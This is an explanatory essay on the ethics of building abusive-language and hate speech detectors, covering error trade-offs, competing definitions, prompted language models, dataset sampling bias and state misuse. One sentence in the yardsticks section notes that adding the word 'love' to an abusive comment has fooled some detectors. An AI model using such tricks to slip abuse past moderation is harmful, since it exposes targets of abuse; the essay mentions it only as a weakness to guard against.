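# Ethics in building and running abusive-language detectors, from dataset design to deployment

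## How abuse detectors work and whom their errors harm

An abusive-language detector is a program that scores text by how likely it is to be abusive, so that a platform can remove it, hide it or send it to a person for review. Abusive language insults, threatens, demeans or harasses a person or group. Hate speech is abuse that targets people because of a characteristic such as race, religion, gender or sexual orientation. Toxicity is a looser label for rude or disrespectful text, so a foul-mouthed comment about a film can be toxic without attacking anyone.

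Platforms use detectors because no staff of moderators could find hateful posts by reading everything users write. On one day in September 2022, users posted 375 million public tweets on Twitter (now X). For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labeled a sample of 540,000 of them. On average across eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, or roughly 225,000 hateful original tweets a day in those languages.

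### From post to decision

When a user submits a comment, the platform passes the text to the detector, sometimes with the user's name, profile and country. The detector returns a score, usually a number between 0 and 1 that represents the probability that the post breaks a rule. Someone at the platform has to choose a threshold, since the language itself doesn't determine one. A post that scores above the threshold counts as abusive, and the platform then removes it, warns the user or sends it to a reviewer's queue, depending on its policy. If the threshold for removal is 0.8, the difference between scoring 0.79 and 0.81 decides whether a post stays up.

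A false positive is an acceptable post that the detector flags as abusive, and a false negative is an abusive post that it misses. The table gives invented counts for 100,000 posts, with abuse about as rare as Tonneau and colleagues found hate speech to be.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 200 | 100 (false negatives) | 300 |
| Acceptable | 600 (false positives) | 99,100 | 99,700 |
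| Total | 800 | 99,200 | 100,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all posts that are abusive, here 300 in 100,000, or 0.3%. Recall is the share of abusive posts that the detector flags, here 200 of 300, or 67%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are abusive, here 200 of 800, or 25%. Three of every four people whose posts this detector flags did nothing wrong. Overall accuracy is a nearly useless measure when abuse is rare, because this detector sorts 99.3% of posts correctly, while a program that never flagged anything would sort 99.7% correctly.

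Precision is poor mostly because abusive posts are rare. This detector wrongly flags only 0.6% of acceptable posts, but there are 332 acceptable posts for every abusive one. If half the posts in a test set were abusive, the same error rates would give a precision of about 99%.

Raising the threshold helps one group of users but harms another. Suppose the platform raises it until the detector flags only 150 posts, 90 of them abusive. Precision rises to 60% and recall drops to 30%. Wrongly flagged posts fall from 600 to 60, while missed abusive posts rise from 100 to 210. On real tweets, Tonneau and colleagues found no threshold that gave both high precision and high recall in any of the eight languages. GPT-5.1, then a leading language model, reached high recall only with very low precision. The scores worked much better for ranking tweets than for deciding which were hateful. About half of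 the hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of scores, so reviewers who started at the top would find a good deal of hate quickly.

### Trained classifiers and prompted language models

Two kinds of detector are now in use. The older is a classifier trained on labelled posts. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes how a platform builds one. Staff turn the platform's policy into guidelines, annotators label posts by those guidelines, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) puts it, the classifier "never actually sees the safety policy". It picks up whatever the posts labelled abusive have in common, so it also picks up any misunderstanding the annotators shared. Such a model is fast and cheap to run. If the policy changes, though, the platform needs new labels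 and must retrain the model, and relabelling the old posts is often impractical.

The newer kind is a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, which receives the policy in plain words along with each post. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that combines an instruction, a policy and a piece of content into one input, from which the model estimates the probability that the content violates the policy. As with older detectors, the platform compares this probability with a threshold, but it can now rewrite the policy without retraining the model. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, see a general shift towards this design as the Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer, goes out of service.

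According to *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), large models given only a definition of the abuse are often more consistent than crowd workers, though not always more accurate. OpenAI, which has an interest in promoting its own model, acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform it, and that the model is slow and costly to run on all content. Internally, the company uses small classifiers to select content that needs a closer look and runs the larger model only on that content. Many platforms may well end up combining the two in a similar way.

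A written policy also controls the model less firmly than it appears to. Palla and colleagues point out that switching from paragraphs to bullet points, or altering punctuation, can change the verdicts. They add that scattered mistakes in a large labelled dataset tend to average out because the data is redundant, whereas a prompt has to express every nuance of the policy itself. Neumann (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argues that this problem will persist as models improve, because a prompt alone cannot fully control what a model does.

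Chance and Chang studied reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves without hostility. They added a statement to the hate speech policy of ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, that reclaimed language is not a violation. Scores for reclaimed uses fell by 0.13 on average, as intended, but scores for hostile uses also fell, by 0.06. The model had become more lenient towards posts containing slurs, but no better at telling the two uses apart.

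Some newer models combine features of both kinds. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested two models that take in written rules and past decisions, as a language model does, but return only a choice or a probability, as a classifier does. One of them, Jev, matched or beat specialised systems on several of five benchmarks. Its confidence scores helped in choosing which posts to send to a person, but they were not consistently calibrated, so a score of 80% did not reliably mean that the model was right 80% of the time.

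### Whom the errors harm

False positives harm the people whose posts are wrongly flagged. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser, 2020), a survey of the field from the standpoint of ethics and human rights, collects cases from the press. Black activists reported that Facebook deleted posts in which they described their own experiences of racism. Activists and journalists in the Middle East said that algorithms had mistaken their posts for terrorist propaganda and removed their accounts. These cases show that the harm happens, but not how often. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a more systematic study of hate speech detection in TikTok comments, found that high-confidence false positives clustered on criticism of immigration policy. Raising the detector's threshold would not fix these, because it removes only low-confidence errors.

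False negatives harm the targets of abuse. When Tonneau and colleagues checked their labelled tweets five months later, 80% of the hateful ones were still online, and tweets with violent hate were no more likely to be gone than the rest. These results reflect Twitter's staffing and priorities as well as its detectors, and the researchers blame the allocation of resources more than the technology.

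*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tests four language models on HateCheck, a set of short sentences in which only the group named changes, so differences in error rates between groups can be attributed to the detector. All four models scored above 95% on balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on hateful and on acceptable sentences. Anyone who approved them on that score alone would have missed gaps in at least two of them. Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than identical statements about other groups, and for DeepSeek the gap was 4.4 points.

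Content moderators report high rates of burn-out, depression and post-traumatic stress, according to Kiritchenko and colleagues. Sparing them is one of the better reasons to automate, but automation shifts more of this harm than it removes, because annotators have to read abuse to train and test the classifiers, and human review, the usual remedy for false positives, exposes people to more of it.

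Detectors harm whole communities when they misread how members talk. Chance and Chang ran eight language-model systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs and labelled by at least five members of the community concerned. They measured the systems' agreement with these labels using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs, and nearly all were below zero for the slur reclaimed in Black communities. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use. However, its makers designed it to screen conversations with chatbots, and the researchers had to translate its "harmful request" flag into a verdict on the slur. The sample is small, but the systems' agreement with community members was clearly poor.

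Detectors harm speakers of languages with little training data in a different way. Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity (2026), in *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation*, report that detectors built mainly on English miss hate in these languages, especially when users mix two languages in one sentence. Translating posts into English first can remove cultural context, which may lead the detector to censor the people it was meant to protect.

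### Free expression and equal dignity

Setting a threshold means weighing the right to freedom of expression against the rights to equality and dignity. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes freedom of expression, and the many countries that protect it in law also limit it where it conflicts with other rights, as in defamation. These limits vary, and the United States protects much hate speech that other countries prohibit. Kiritchenko and colleagues cite evidence that abuse causes psychological harm, that members of marginalised groups can come to believe they are inferior, and that dehumanising language makes others less willing to help them and more willing to hurt them.

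The survey draws on legal scholars to argue that abuse itself silences people. A woman who receives threats whenever she writes about politics may stop doing so, and the public conversation then loses a speaker even though no moderator has deleted anything. If so, leaving abuse online also harms free expression, and protecting dignity is partly a way of protecting speech. Many people will side with speech if they see the conflict only as one between speech and injured feelings.

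I think this argument is right as far as it goes, and most people who run a forum would naturally agree. It shows that inaction is not neutral, but not how many wrongly flagged posts are acceptable for each abusive post caught. In the worked example above, the lower threshold catches 110 more abusive posts but wrongly flags 540 more, and the fact that abuse silences people doesn't settle whether that trade-off is worthwhile. The argument also counts against a detector whose false positives fall on the groups it is supposed to protect, since deleting a Black user's post describing racism silences the kind of speaker the argument is about.

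Kiritchenko and colleagues relay the worry that companies' largely unchecked control over speech may be more dangerous than government intervention. Neumann notes that X and Meta have since reduced enforcement in the name of free speech. Tonneau and colleagues doubt that cutting human review in favour of automation protects free speech, since a detector working alone both leaves more hate online and removes more legitimate speech. Removing hate conflicts least with protecting legitimate speech when the hate is severe, because people agree about such cases more often and errors should be fewer. For milder cases, a platform can reduce a post's visibility without removing it.

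### Yardsticks for the whole life of a detector

The survey by Kiritchenko and colleagues is a convenient ethical checklist for abuse detection. It takes eight principles from a Harvard study of 36 documents on AI ethics, written by governments, companies and advocacy groups, and applies them to the field. Promotion of human values, for example, means balancing expression and dignity. Fairness and non-discrimination means that a detector should work equally well on posts by and about different groups. Transparency and explainability requires proper documentation and reasons that a lay user can follow. Privacy means protecting the people whose posts are in the datasets.

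Safety and security covers the consequences of both kinds of error and resistance to attempts to fool the detector. For example, adding the word "love" to an abusive comment has made some models classify it as not abusive. Accountability requires audits, appeals and clear legal responsibility. Human control of technology means that machines should not moderate alone and that users can ask for a human moderator. Professional responsibility means that builders should consult the people affected and turn down harmful projects, such as a detector that a government could use against dissidents.

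The principles are unranked and can conflict. The survey warns, for example, that transparency can do harm where it ignores privacy. They are still useful as a checklist, though builders have often not checked them. *What is the social benefit of hate speech detection research?* (Wong, 2024) applied a similar set of eight principles to 48 hate speech detection systems published between 2016 and 2020. It found that 39 fully met the standard for reliability, which covers consistent and repeatable operation, but 46 showed no evidence of accountability, which includes ethics review and the involvement of affected people. Wong worked from public documents about the training data, so a team that obtained ethics approval but never mentioned it would count as a failure.

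Kiritchenko and colleagues want ethical checks at every stage, from the first definition of the task to deployment, because a mistake made early is hard to repair later. The stages run roughly as follows, each with its main question:

- **Deciding what to detect:** who defines abuse, and should anyone build this detector at all?
- **Collecting posts:** whose words go into the dataset, and on what terms?
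- **Labelling:** whose judgement counts, and what does the reading do to them?
- **Training and testing:** which groups bear more of the errors, and will the results hold on real traffic?
- **Putting the detector into use:** what happens to a flagged post, and when does a person look at it?
- **Explaining and hearing appeals:** can an author learn the reason and get a wrong decision reversed?
- **Monitoring and retiring:** who notices when language has moved on, and who can switch the detector off?

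## Deciding what to detect and whether to build a detector

A detector starts from someone's definition of abuse, and its error rates measure how often it departs from that definition. If the definition leaves out attacks on a group, a detector with perfect recall will still miss them all.

Builders have no standard definition of hate speech to adopt, because legislators, platforms and researchers have never agreed on one, as *HatePRISM* (2025) points out. Computer scientists often use the United Nations definition, which covers any communication that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of who they are. This definition includes both calls for massacre and clichéd jokes about a nationality.

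### Toxicity, offensive language and hate speech

Perspective defines a comment as toxic if its rudeness or unreasonableness would probably drive others out of the conversation, though the people who labelled its training comments may not have used the word that way. Offensive language usually means strong rudeness, often with swearing, and what offends depends on the audience. Hate speech depends on the target and the reason for the attack, so a post can be hateful without a rude word in it. In *THOS* (2023), a labelled set of tweets, about 55% of the hateful ones contained no offensive language.

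Some kinds of abuse span multiple posts. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) describes cyberbullying as repeated attacks over time on someone who can't fight back. A detector that scores one message at a time can't detect that repetition.

Definitions of hate speech also differ in whom they cover. *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?* (Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner, 2020) compares the guidelines of six English datasets. One of them, published by Waseem and Hovy in 2016, concerns attacks on minorities and counts criticism of a minority as hate speech if it lacks a well-founded argument. HatEval, from 2019, covers only immigrants and women. Its list of hateful content includes describing an ethnic group as a competitor for government resources, so a complaint that newcomers get public housing first could count as hate speech. A detector trained on TikTok comments would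 score better under that rule, because some of its confident "false positives" on criticism of immigration policy would be correct.

*HateDay* (2024) compared academic datasets with real traffic and found that the datasets don't emphasise the groups that users attack most often.

The table applies three definitions to a post that calls refugees parasites who live off hard-working taxpayers. The post contains no slur and no threat. One definition is Perspective's, and the other two come from Twitter datasets by Davidson and colleagues (2017) and Toraman and colleagues (2022). *Leveraging Annotator Disagreement for Text Classification* (2024) summarises the guidelines for both datasets.

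| Definition | What it asks | Verdict on the post |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (Perspective) | Is the comment rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave? | Probably toxic |
| Hate speech (Davidson and colleagues) | Does it express hatred of a group, or aim to insult or humiliate its members? | Hate speech |
| Hate speech (Toraman and colleagues) | Does it threaten people, or call for violence against them, because of a trait they share? | Offensive, not hate speech, because it only insults |

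A platform that removes hate speech but tolerates offence would delete some posts under Davidson and colleagues' definition that it would keep under Toraman and colleagues', although both datasets use the label "hate".

Fortuna and colleagues measured how similar such labels are. They converted each message into a list of numbers that reflects its words, then averaged the messages under each label to get one point per label. Two labels' points should be close together if annotators gave those labels to similar messages. Davidson and colleagues' hate speech label was close to HatEval's but far from Waseem and Hovy's. Waseem and Hovy's "sexism" was closer to general toxicity in a set of Wikipedia comments than to "misogyny" in another Twitter dataset, although "sexism" and "misogyny" have nearly the same definition. Labels could be inconsistent even within one dataset. Insults are a type of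 toxicity in the Wikipedia set, yet its annotators marked 301 comments as insults but not as toxic.

The researchers then ran Perspective on the six datasets. It detected hate speech best in Davidson and colleagues' tweets, less well in HatEval and worst in the Wikipedia comments. Some of these gaps come from topic and platform, since people write differently on Wikipedia and Twitter. Still, a team that merges two datasets because their labels match may be training its model on contradictory examples. Fortuna and colleagues recommend definitions that list the cases they cover, and separate labels for types such as threats, grouped under broader labels. Teams then choose separately whether annotators should apply the definitions or report their own reactions.

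### Turning a law into questions a model can answer

A builder who distrusts home-made definitions can borrow one from a legislature. American law offers little to borrow, because the First Amendment protects most expressions of hatred. The European Union's 2008 Framework Decision on racism and xenophobia is more useful, because it obliges every member state to punish certain kinds of incitement. Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues (2020), in *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*, translated it into yes-or-no questions, roughly as follows:

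1. Does the post refer to a group of people, or to a person as a member of one?
2. Do race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin define that group?
3. Does the post incite hatred or violence against it?

A post is punishable only if all three answers are yes. The Framework Decision leaves the meaning of "incite" to national courts, so the researchers turned to German case law. Under that case law, a post incites hatred only if its author intends to create or deepen a hostile attitude towards the group and the words are capable of doing so; contempt alone is not enough. Calls to drive people out by force count as inciting violence.

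The post about refugees fails at the second question because "refugees" is too general a term to identify a race, religion or nationality. It would be punishable if it said "Muslims" instead, and Zufall and colleagues give a nearly identical sentence as an example of incitement to hatred. The list also excludes women, gay people and disabled people. Member states may go further than the EU minimum, and German law, which protects "sections of the population", covers refugees.

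Breaking the legal question into smaller ones helped people more than it helped models. In a trial with 156 invented posts, German prosecutors agreed closely about which were punishable. Laypeople who worked from the text of the statute agreed very little, and those who answered the smaller questions did better. On the full set of about 1,000 posts, two laypeople reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.53 on whether a post targeted a protected group and 0.56 on whether it incited anything, but only 0.33 on the final verdict. Even with the smaller questions, their kappa for incitement to hatred alone was only 0.11.

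A model trained directly on the verdict found 28% of the punishable posts, with a precision of 69%. Separate models for group and conduct, with their answers combined by rule, found 43%, with a precision of 41%. With only 40 punishable posts in the data, neither approach clearly wins on accuracy. A better reason to split the task is that a prosecutor can see which answer was wrong. The direct model marked a call to castrate and imprison gay men as punishable, which it isn't under the Framework Decision, and missed a chant about building a metro line to Auschwitz. A prosecutor couldn't tell from a single score that the first mistake was about the group and the second about an allusion.

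The study also included 425 German tweets that an earlier competition had labelled abusive or insulting, and fewer than 1% of them were punishable. A company that removes everything its abuse detector flags, and tells the public it is removing illegal content, is therefore probably removing mostly legal speech. Zufall and colleagues advise against using any such system without human supervision.

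### Abuse that the usual tasks leave out

Jurgens, Chandrasekharan and Hemphill (2019), in *A Just and Comprehensive Strategy for Using NLP to Address Online Abuse*, argue that researchers have concentrated on overt insults and neglected both subtler and more dangerous abuse. Dangerous abuse may use words that look harmless. A phone number, for example, is useful in a post that urges people to ring their representative but menacing in a harassment campaign. Subtle abuse includes condescension, flattering stereotypes and telling people that their troubles aren't so bad. Context can also change whether a message is harmful, as with praise for losing weight, which is kind in a dieting forum but dangerous in one that promotes anorexia. They warn that victims suffer further when a system's decisions imply that what happened to them wasn't abuse.

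Their case is strongest for dangerous abuse, where a missed post can lead to someone's injury, and weaker for subtle abuse. If trained annotators can hardly agree on what incites hatred, they are unlikely to agree on what is condescending, and a detector built on their labels would flag many ordinary remarks. Jurgens and colleagues would partly avoid this by having the detector prompt people to reconsider their posts instead of deleting them. They also ask builders to specify who will use the labels, since a moderator who wants to see the worst posts first needs a different tool from a company that wants to delete posts automatically.

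In *It ain't all good*, a chapter that draws on work with Nanna Bonde Thylstrup, Talat Khan (2021) objects to the category "toxic" itself. The argument starts from the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who held that nothing is inherently dirty. Shoes are fine on the floor and dirty on the dining table, so "dirt" describes a breach of somebody's order. Talat Khan argues that "toxic" likewise records a judgement about which speech disturbs a community, though the word suggests that the harm is in the sentence. A detector then presents that judgement as a neutral measurement. This most harms people whose speech already strikes the majority as out of place, including speakers of African American English.

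Talat Khan collects early public tests of Perspective in which the statement that Hitler was an anti-Semite scored 0.70 for toxicity, while a polite claim that some races are inferior scored 0.18. A detector that measures rudeness can miss politely worded racism. Gibson, Docherty and Gillespie (2023), in *Health and toxicity in content moderation*, similarly find that talk of "healthy" and "toxic" conversation often avoids the hardest problems of democratic government, such as who gets to set the rules.

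The comparison with dirt has a limit, because a death threat harms its target whatever the community thinks of it. But the comparison is still a strong argument against using a single toxicity score for every community. It also raises the question of whose standard the detector enforces, which builders can answer.

### Whether detection is the right tool

In *Is hate speech detection the solution the world wants?*, Parker and Ruths (2023) searched two large databases for computer science papers on hate speech and found that nearly 90% dealt only with automated detection. They then read 35 texts by governments, nonprofits and platforms about how to respond to hate speech, and found almost no discussion of automated detection. Governments wanted control over the rules and expected platforms to do the work. Nonprofits often portrayed governments and platforms as villains because of surveillance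 or censorship. Parker and Ruths, who have built detectors themselves, conclude that researchers should ask these groups what tools they need before building more.

A policy document's failure to mention the technology is weak evidence that nobody wants it, and 35 English-language texts are a small sample. Platforms were relying on detection long before the study appeared. AEI's *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation* quotes Mark Zuckerberg telling Congress in 2021 that AI accounted for more than 95% of the hate speech Facebook took down. That figure shows that Facebook relied on AI, but it doesn't measure how well the AI worked, because it leaves out the hate speech that stayed up.

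The best reply to Parker and Ruths is the sheer number of posts. If a moderator needed ten seconds per post, reading one day's 375 million public tweets would take about 130,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Nobody will hire that many moderators, so a program has to choose which posts people review. This justifies using detectors to sort posts, which the ones Tonneau and colleagues tested did fairly well, much more than it justifies letting them delete posts. *HateDay* concludes that high rates of moderation are achievable only with substantial human oversight. Volume also doesn't justify a detector on a small site. At the same pace, one person can read a forum's 500 daily comments in under an hour and a half, and that person will know the regular users.

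Removing toxic posts distorts the content of a discussion, and would do so even if everyone agreed on what was hateful and the detector never made a mistake. For *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024), Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz removed the toxic tweets from a set of 5 million American political tweets and measured how far the overall content shifted. The change was about as large as deleting 4 of 67 topics at random. People discuss some subjects in angrier language than others, so removing toxic posts removes more of the discussion of those subjects. This distortion is a good reason to prefer a narrow definition of what to detect.

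Gillespie (2023), in *The Fact of Content Moderation*, adds that researchers needn't solve the platforms' problems as the platforms define them. A university group might do more good by studying why a site's design rewards abuse, or by helping a charity organise counterspeech, than by building another classifier.

### Consulting the people affected

In Wong's review, almost no systems showed evidence that their builders had involved affected people. Consultation helps most before the team has fixed the definition, because the labels are hard to change afterwards. It works better with borderline posts, like the one about refugees, than with abstract principles. A team needs to hear from targets of abuse and from people whose acceptable posts detectors remove. These are often the same people, and they may want more removal in one case and less in another.

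Teams often consult the people who are easiest to reach. *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (2024) reports workshops with 18 people on tools that try to prevent toxic messages. The participants were moderators, experts on online hate (one from a British charity), human-computer interaction researchers, and users who had sent toxic messages and regretted it. Most projects consult a narrower range of people, and including senders is unusual but sensible. Still, none of the groups consisted of people chosen because others had abused them.

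During Finland's 2017 municipal elections, several organisations worked with researchers to build a system that monitored candidates' social media posts for hate speech. According to *The Datafication of Hate* (2020), the detector worked adequately, but only after the team had reduced hate speech to a crude scale and a model based largely on individual words. The partner organisations had hoped for efficiency and neutrality, but they were more critical of the system after the monitoring than before it. Building it had also drawn the researchers' attention away from working with the partners. The partners might have reached the same view with much less work if the team had discussed, before building the detector, what a crude scale would miss.

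Consultation can also change who chooses the examples. *Ethical Scaling for Content Moderation* (Udupa, Maronikolakis and colleagues, 2022) draws on AI4Dignity, a project in which fact-checkers in Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya gathered and labelled hateful posts from their own countries. This is less direct than asking the targets themselves, because fact-checkers are intermediaries. Even with the fact-checkers' help, the team judged it nearly impossible for existing machine-learning methods to keep pace with hateful language.

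### The same detector in other hands

A censor can take a program that ranks posts by how hateful they are and retrain it on different examples to rank them by how disloyal they are. With a prompted language model, the censor doesn't need examples and can just rewrite the policy in the prompt. Researchers call this dual use. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) defines it for language technology as the malicious reuse of work that was developed without harmful intent.

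Kaffee and colleagues surveyed people in the field and received 48 complete responses, mostly from Europe and North America. About 77% called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, 46% thought about it often or always, and 31.8% did nothing to prevent misuse of their work. People who care about the subject were more likely to finish the survey, so the field as a whole probably does less. Kaffee and colleagues also offer a checklist of eight questions. These include whether companies or governments could use the work for surveillance, whether anyone could use it to oppress marginalised groups, and whether an ethics board has reviewed it for dual use.

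Their definition focuses on harm without official permission and sets aside "sanction", meaning penalties that those in power regard as justified. Taken literally, this excludes a government that uses a detector to punish critics under its own laws, which is the case that builders of abuse detectors have most reason to fear. The checklist is the better guide here because its question about surveillance mentions governments.

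The term "dual use" also doesn't fit when a system's intended use is the problem. Leins, Lau and Baldwin (2020), in *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death*, examined a published model that predicted prison terms from Chinese court records. They asked whether a conference should have accepted the paper presenting it, who should have decided, and on what basis. That paper mentioned no ethics review, and its data contained identifiable defendants. But their main concern was the model's intended use, because decisions about human freedom may require more than an algorithm can provide.

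Leins and colleagues acknowledge that they have no full answer to who should decide. The reviewers of the paper they discuss had no ethical rule to apply. The next year, the same conference told authors that it could reject papers on ethical grounds. Leins and colleagues welcome this change, but doubt that a professional association should act as gatekeeper or has the resources to do so. They suggest a structured risk assessment with every model release. This would at least leave a record, though the people completing it would usually be those who want to publish.

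Police already use abuse detectors. Spain's National Office Against Hate Crimes, part of the interior ministry, has used a system called HaterNet to find hate speech on Twitter and track how it changes. Its developers reported in 2019 that they had trained it on tweets labelled by experts and added network analysis to map the results. Because they built it for this purpose, the test that Leins and colleagues apply fits better than the idea of misuse. Much depends on the output. A chart of anti-Muslim posts by week can help police protect mosques without naming anyone, while a list of accounts puts individuals under suspicion because of a score.

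The choice of what to detect matters more when a state attaches penalties to the category. In March 2025 the news site Axios reported that the US State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of foreign students and revoke the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. A month later the US immigration service said it would count antisemitic activity on social media against people who apply for visas, residence or other benefits. Antisemitism is a standard target of hate speech detectors, and people disagree sharply about which criticism of Israel it includes. When immigration officials apply the category, that disagreement can affect whether someone stays in the country, as well as whether their post stays on a platform. Farrell (2023) observes that governments' motives for limiting hate speech are not always transparent. A builder who hands over a detector has little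 say over the purpose it is used for.

### Questions that should stop a project

A bad answer to any of these is reason enough to stop, at least until the answer changes.

- Can people from the groups concerned apply the definition to borderline posts and mostly agree? If not, the detector will enforce one faction's reading, or noise.
- Is there more to read than people could manage? A site that can afford to have someone read everything has little to gain from a detector.
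- Who will act on a flagged post, and do they have the time? Without reviewers, a tool that someone designed for sorting soon becomes a tool for deleting.
- Do the people it is meant to protect want it, and could their objection still change the plan?
- Would it do harm even if it worked perfectly? Better accuracy makes such a detector worse.
- Could the owner, or a government with power over the owner, use it to identify and punish speakers? If so, the team needs limits that it can enforce itself, such as releasing only totals and never account names.
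- Does anyone outside the team have the authority to say no?

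## Collecting, documenting and sharing the posts

Once a team has settled on a definition, it needs posts that fit it, and random sampling finds very few. At the average prevalence of 0.7% that *HateDay* found on Twitter, collecting 1,000 hateful posts means reading about 143,000. With three annotators per post and ten seconds per judgement, this would take nearly 1,200 hours, almost all of it spent on posts that aren't hateful. *HateDay* used random samples because its aim was to measure real traffic. Its 36 annotators labelled 20,000 tweets each and found 31 hateful ones in the Kenyan sample.

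### Ways of finding abuse

Most teams search for abuse instead, usually by keyword. For *Hate Lingo* (2018), researchers gathered tweets containing terms from Hatebase, an online catalogue of hateful expressions, and kept those that mentioned another account and included a word such as "you". That left 28,318 tweets, and annotators judged 97.8% of a sample to be hate speech. With this method, annotators read few posts that aren't abusive. But the search finds only abuse that uses the listed words in the listed spellings. It would probably miss most hateful posts without offensive language, like many of those in *THOS*.

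Other methods need more reading or distort the sample differently. Boosted random sampling starts with a random sample and adds posts from likely offenders. One large Wikipedia dataset, for example, includes extra comments by users whom the site had blocked for personal attacks. It covers many topics, but only 9.6% of the comments are abusive, and the added ones come only from users Wikipedia had caught. Another team took comments from Facebook pages on subjects that attract abuse, and 58% of its dataset is abusive. A detector trained on such a dataset gets many examples from a few disputes but few from the rest of Facebook.

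Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, mention a proposal to sample controversial posts, such as Reddit posts with similar numbers of upvotes and downvotes. This should cover a wider range of topics but would miss abuse that nobody disputes. Researchers can avoid searching for abuse by using comments that moderators have already removed, but they then have to filter out spam and sexual content.

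*Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review* (Vidgen and Derczynski, 2020) covers 63 public datasets. On average, 36.7% of the posts in a dataset were abusive, and the share ranged from 1% to 100%.

### Topic words and prolific authors

In 2019 the most widely used dataset in the field was Waseem and Hovy's collection of sexist and racist tweets. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, looked for the words that best predicted its abusive label. They used pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often chance would bring them together:

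PMI = log [ P(word and abusive) / (P(word) × P(abusive)) ]

In a Twitter dataset close to a random sample, the top ten words were swear words, insults and slurs. In Waseem and Hovy's dataset, the top four were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". The search had returned many tweets about whether women should commentate on football, and those tweets were often sexist.

Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on this dataset and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It labelled 70% of them abusive, when at most 5% were. When they removed 25 such topic words from the dataset and retrained the classifier, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 80.5 to 74.7. Some of its apparent success at detecting subtle sexism had come from recognising words about sport.

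Authorship was as skewed as the topics. Two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets, and a single account wrote 99% of the racist ones, 1,915 tweets in all. A classifier could do well on racism by learning one person's style and labeling everyone else's tweets harmless. Two research teams had reported that adding information about authors improved detection, but both had tested this only on this dataset.

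Other datasets had similar problems. In one, almost 80% of the 256 uses of the identity term "Jew" were in abusive posts. (Identity terms are words that name a social group.) In the Facebook dataset, common Arabic first names predicted abuse, so a detector trained on it could flag a Muslim user for greeting a friend by name.

Razo and Kübler suspected that some of these differences came from the platforms, since Wiegand and colleagues had compared datasets from different sites. They drew boosted and topic-based samples of 20,000 posts from the same Wikipedia comments, then did the same with comments from another site, Civil Comments. Abuse was still harder to detect in the topic-based samples. F1 for abusive posts was 52 with topic-based sampling and 66 with boosted sampling on Wikipedia, and 29 and 34 on Civil Comments. The gap between the two sites was much larger, about 32 points with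 boosted sampling, but their labels came from different schemes, so the platform may not explain all of it. The result is a good reason to sample from more than one site, but doing so doesn't solve the football problem.

Some of the remedies are easy. A team can limit the number of posts per author, and it can add random posts containing the suspicious words, so that "football" appears mostly in harmless tweets. Listing the most predictive words takes little time and would have exposed this problem before publication. Testing on someone else's dataset is a stricter check. A classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets scored between 53 and 62 on five other datasets, while classifiers trained on the three boosted random datasets all scored above 70 on one another's data. Differences in definition probably explain some of that gap.

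### Languages, countries and targets

A dataset free of such quirks can still leave out most of the world. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *From Languages to Geographies*, surveyed 75 hate speech datasets in eight languages. English accounted for all of them in 2016 but only 39% by 2023, when Arabic ranked second. The researchers also used tweet coordinates and profile locations to work out where users lived. The United States and Britain dominated the English posts, while India, Nigeria and Pakistan were heavily underrepresented relative to their share of English speakers. Jordan dominated the Arabic posts, mainly because the largest Arabic dataset concentrated on users there. These shares are rough because the researchers could locate the users behind only 8% of the posts in the English datasets.

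The country where a post was written matters because the same word can mean different things in different places. A short form of "Pakistani" is an ordinary abbreviation in Pakistan and a slur in Britain. A detector trained on British posts could therefore flag Pakistanis for naming their own nationality. Annotators from another country can make the same mistake. For one widely used set of English tweets, 48% of the crowd workers were from Venezuela. For about two-thirds of the Spanish and Arabic datasets, the creators stated where both the posts and the annotators came from, and these places at least partly matched. None of the English datasets came with both pieces of information.

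Collecting posts locally is a lot of work. *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin et al., 2025) gathered tweets in 15 African languages, of which Twitter's search tools supported only Amharic and Tigrinya. Native speakers listed hateful, abusive and controversial words, and social media influencers asked their followers to add more through an anonymous form. Most of the Hausa tweets that the search found were still harmless, partly because a word that means "friend" in northern Nigeria can be an insult in the south. For Hausa and several other languages, annotators had to pick out likely abuse by eye before the proper labelling began.

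For Kinyarwanda and Twi, native speakers found every tweet by hand, partly from the accounts of public figures who often post abuse. This avoids relying on poor search tools, but a few authors may again supply most of the abuse. The number of hateful tweets also varied by language, with 147 in the Zulu set and 3,974 in the Swahili set. Most of the hateful Swahili tweets attacked people's ethnicity, while most of the Tigrinya ones attacked their politics, so a list of targets written for one language would have been a poor fit for the other.

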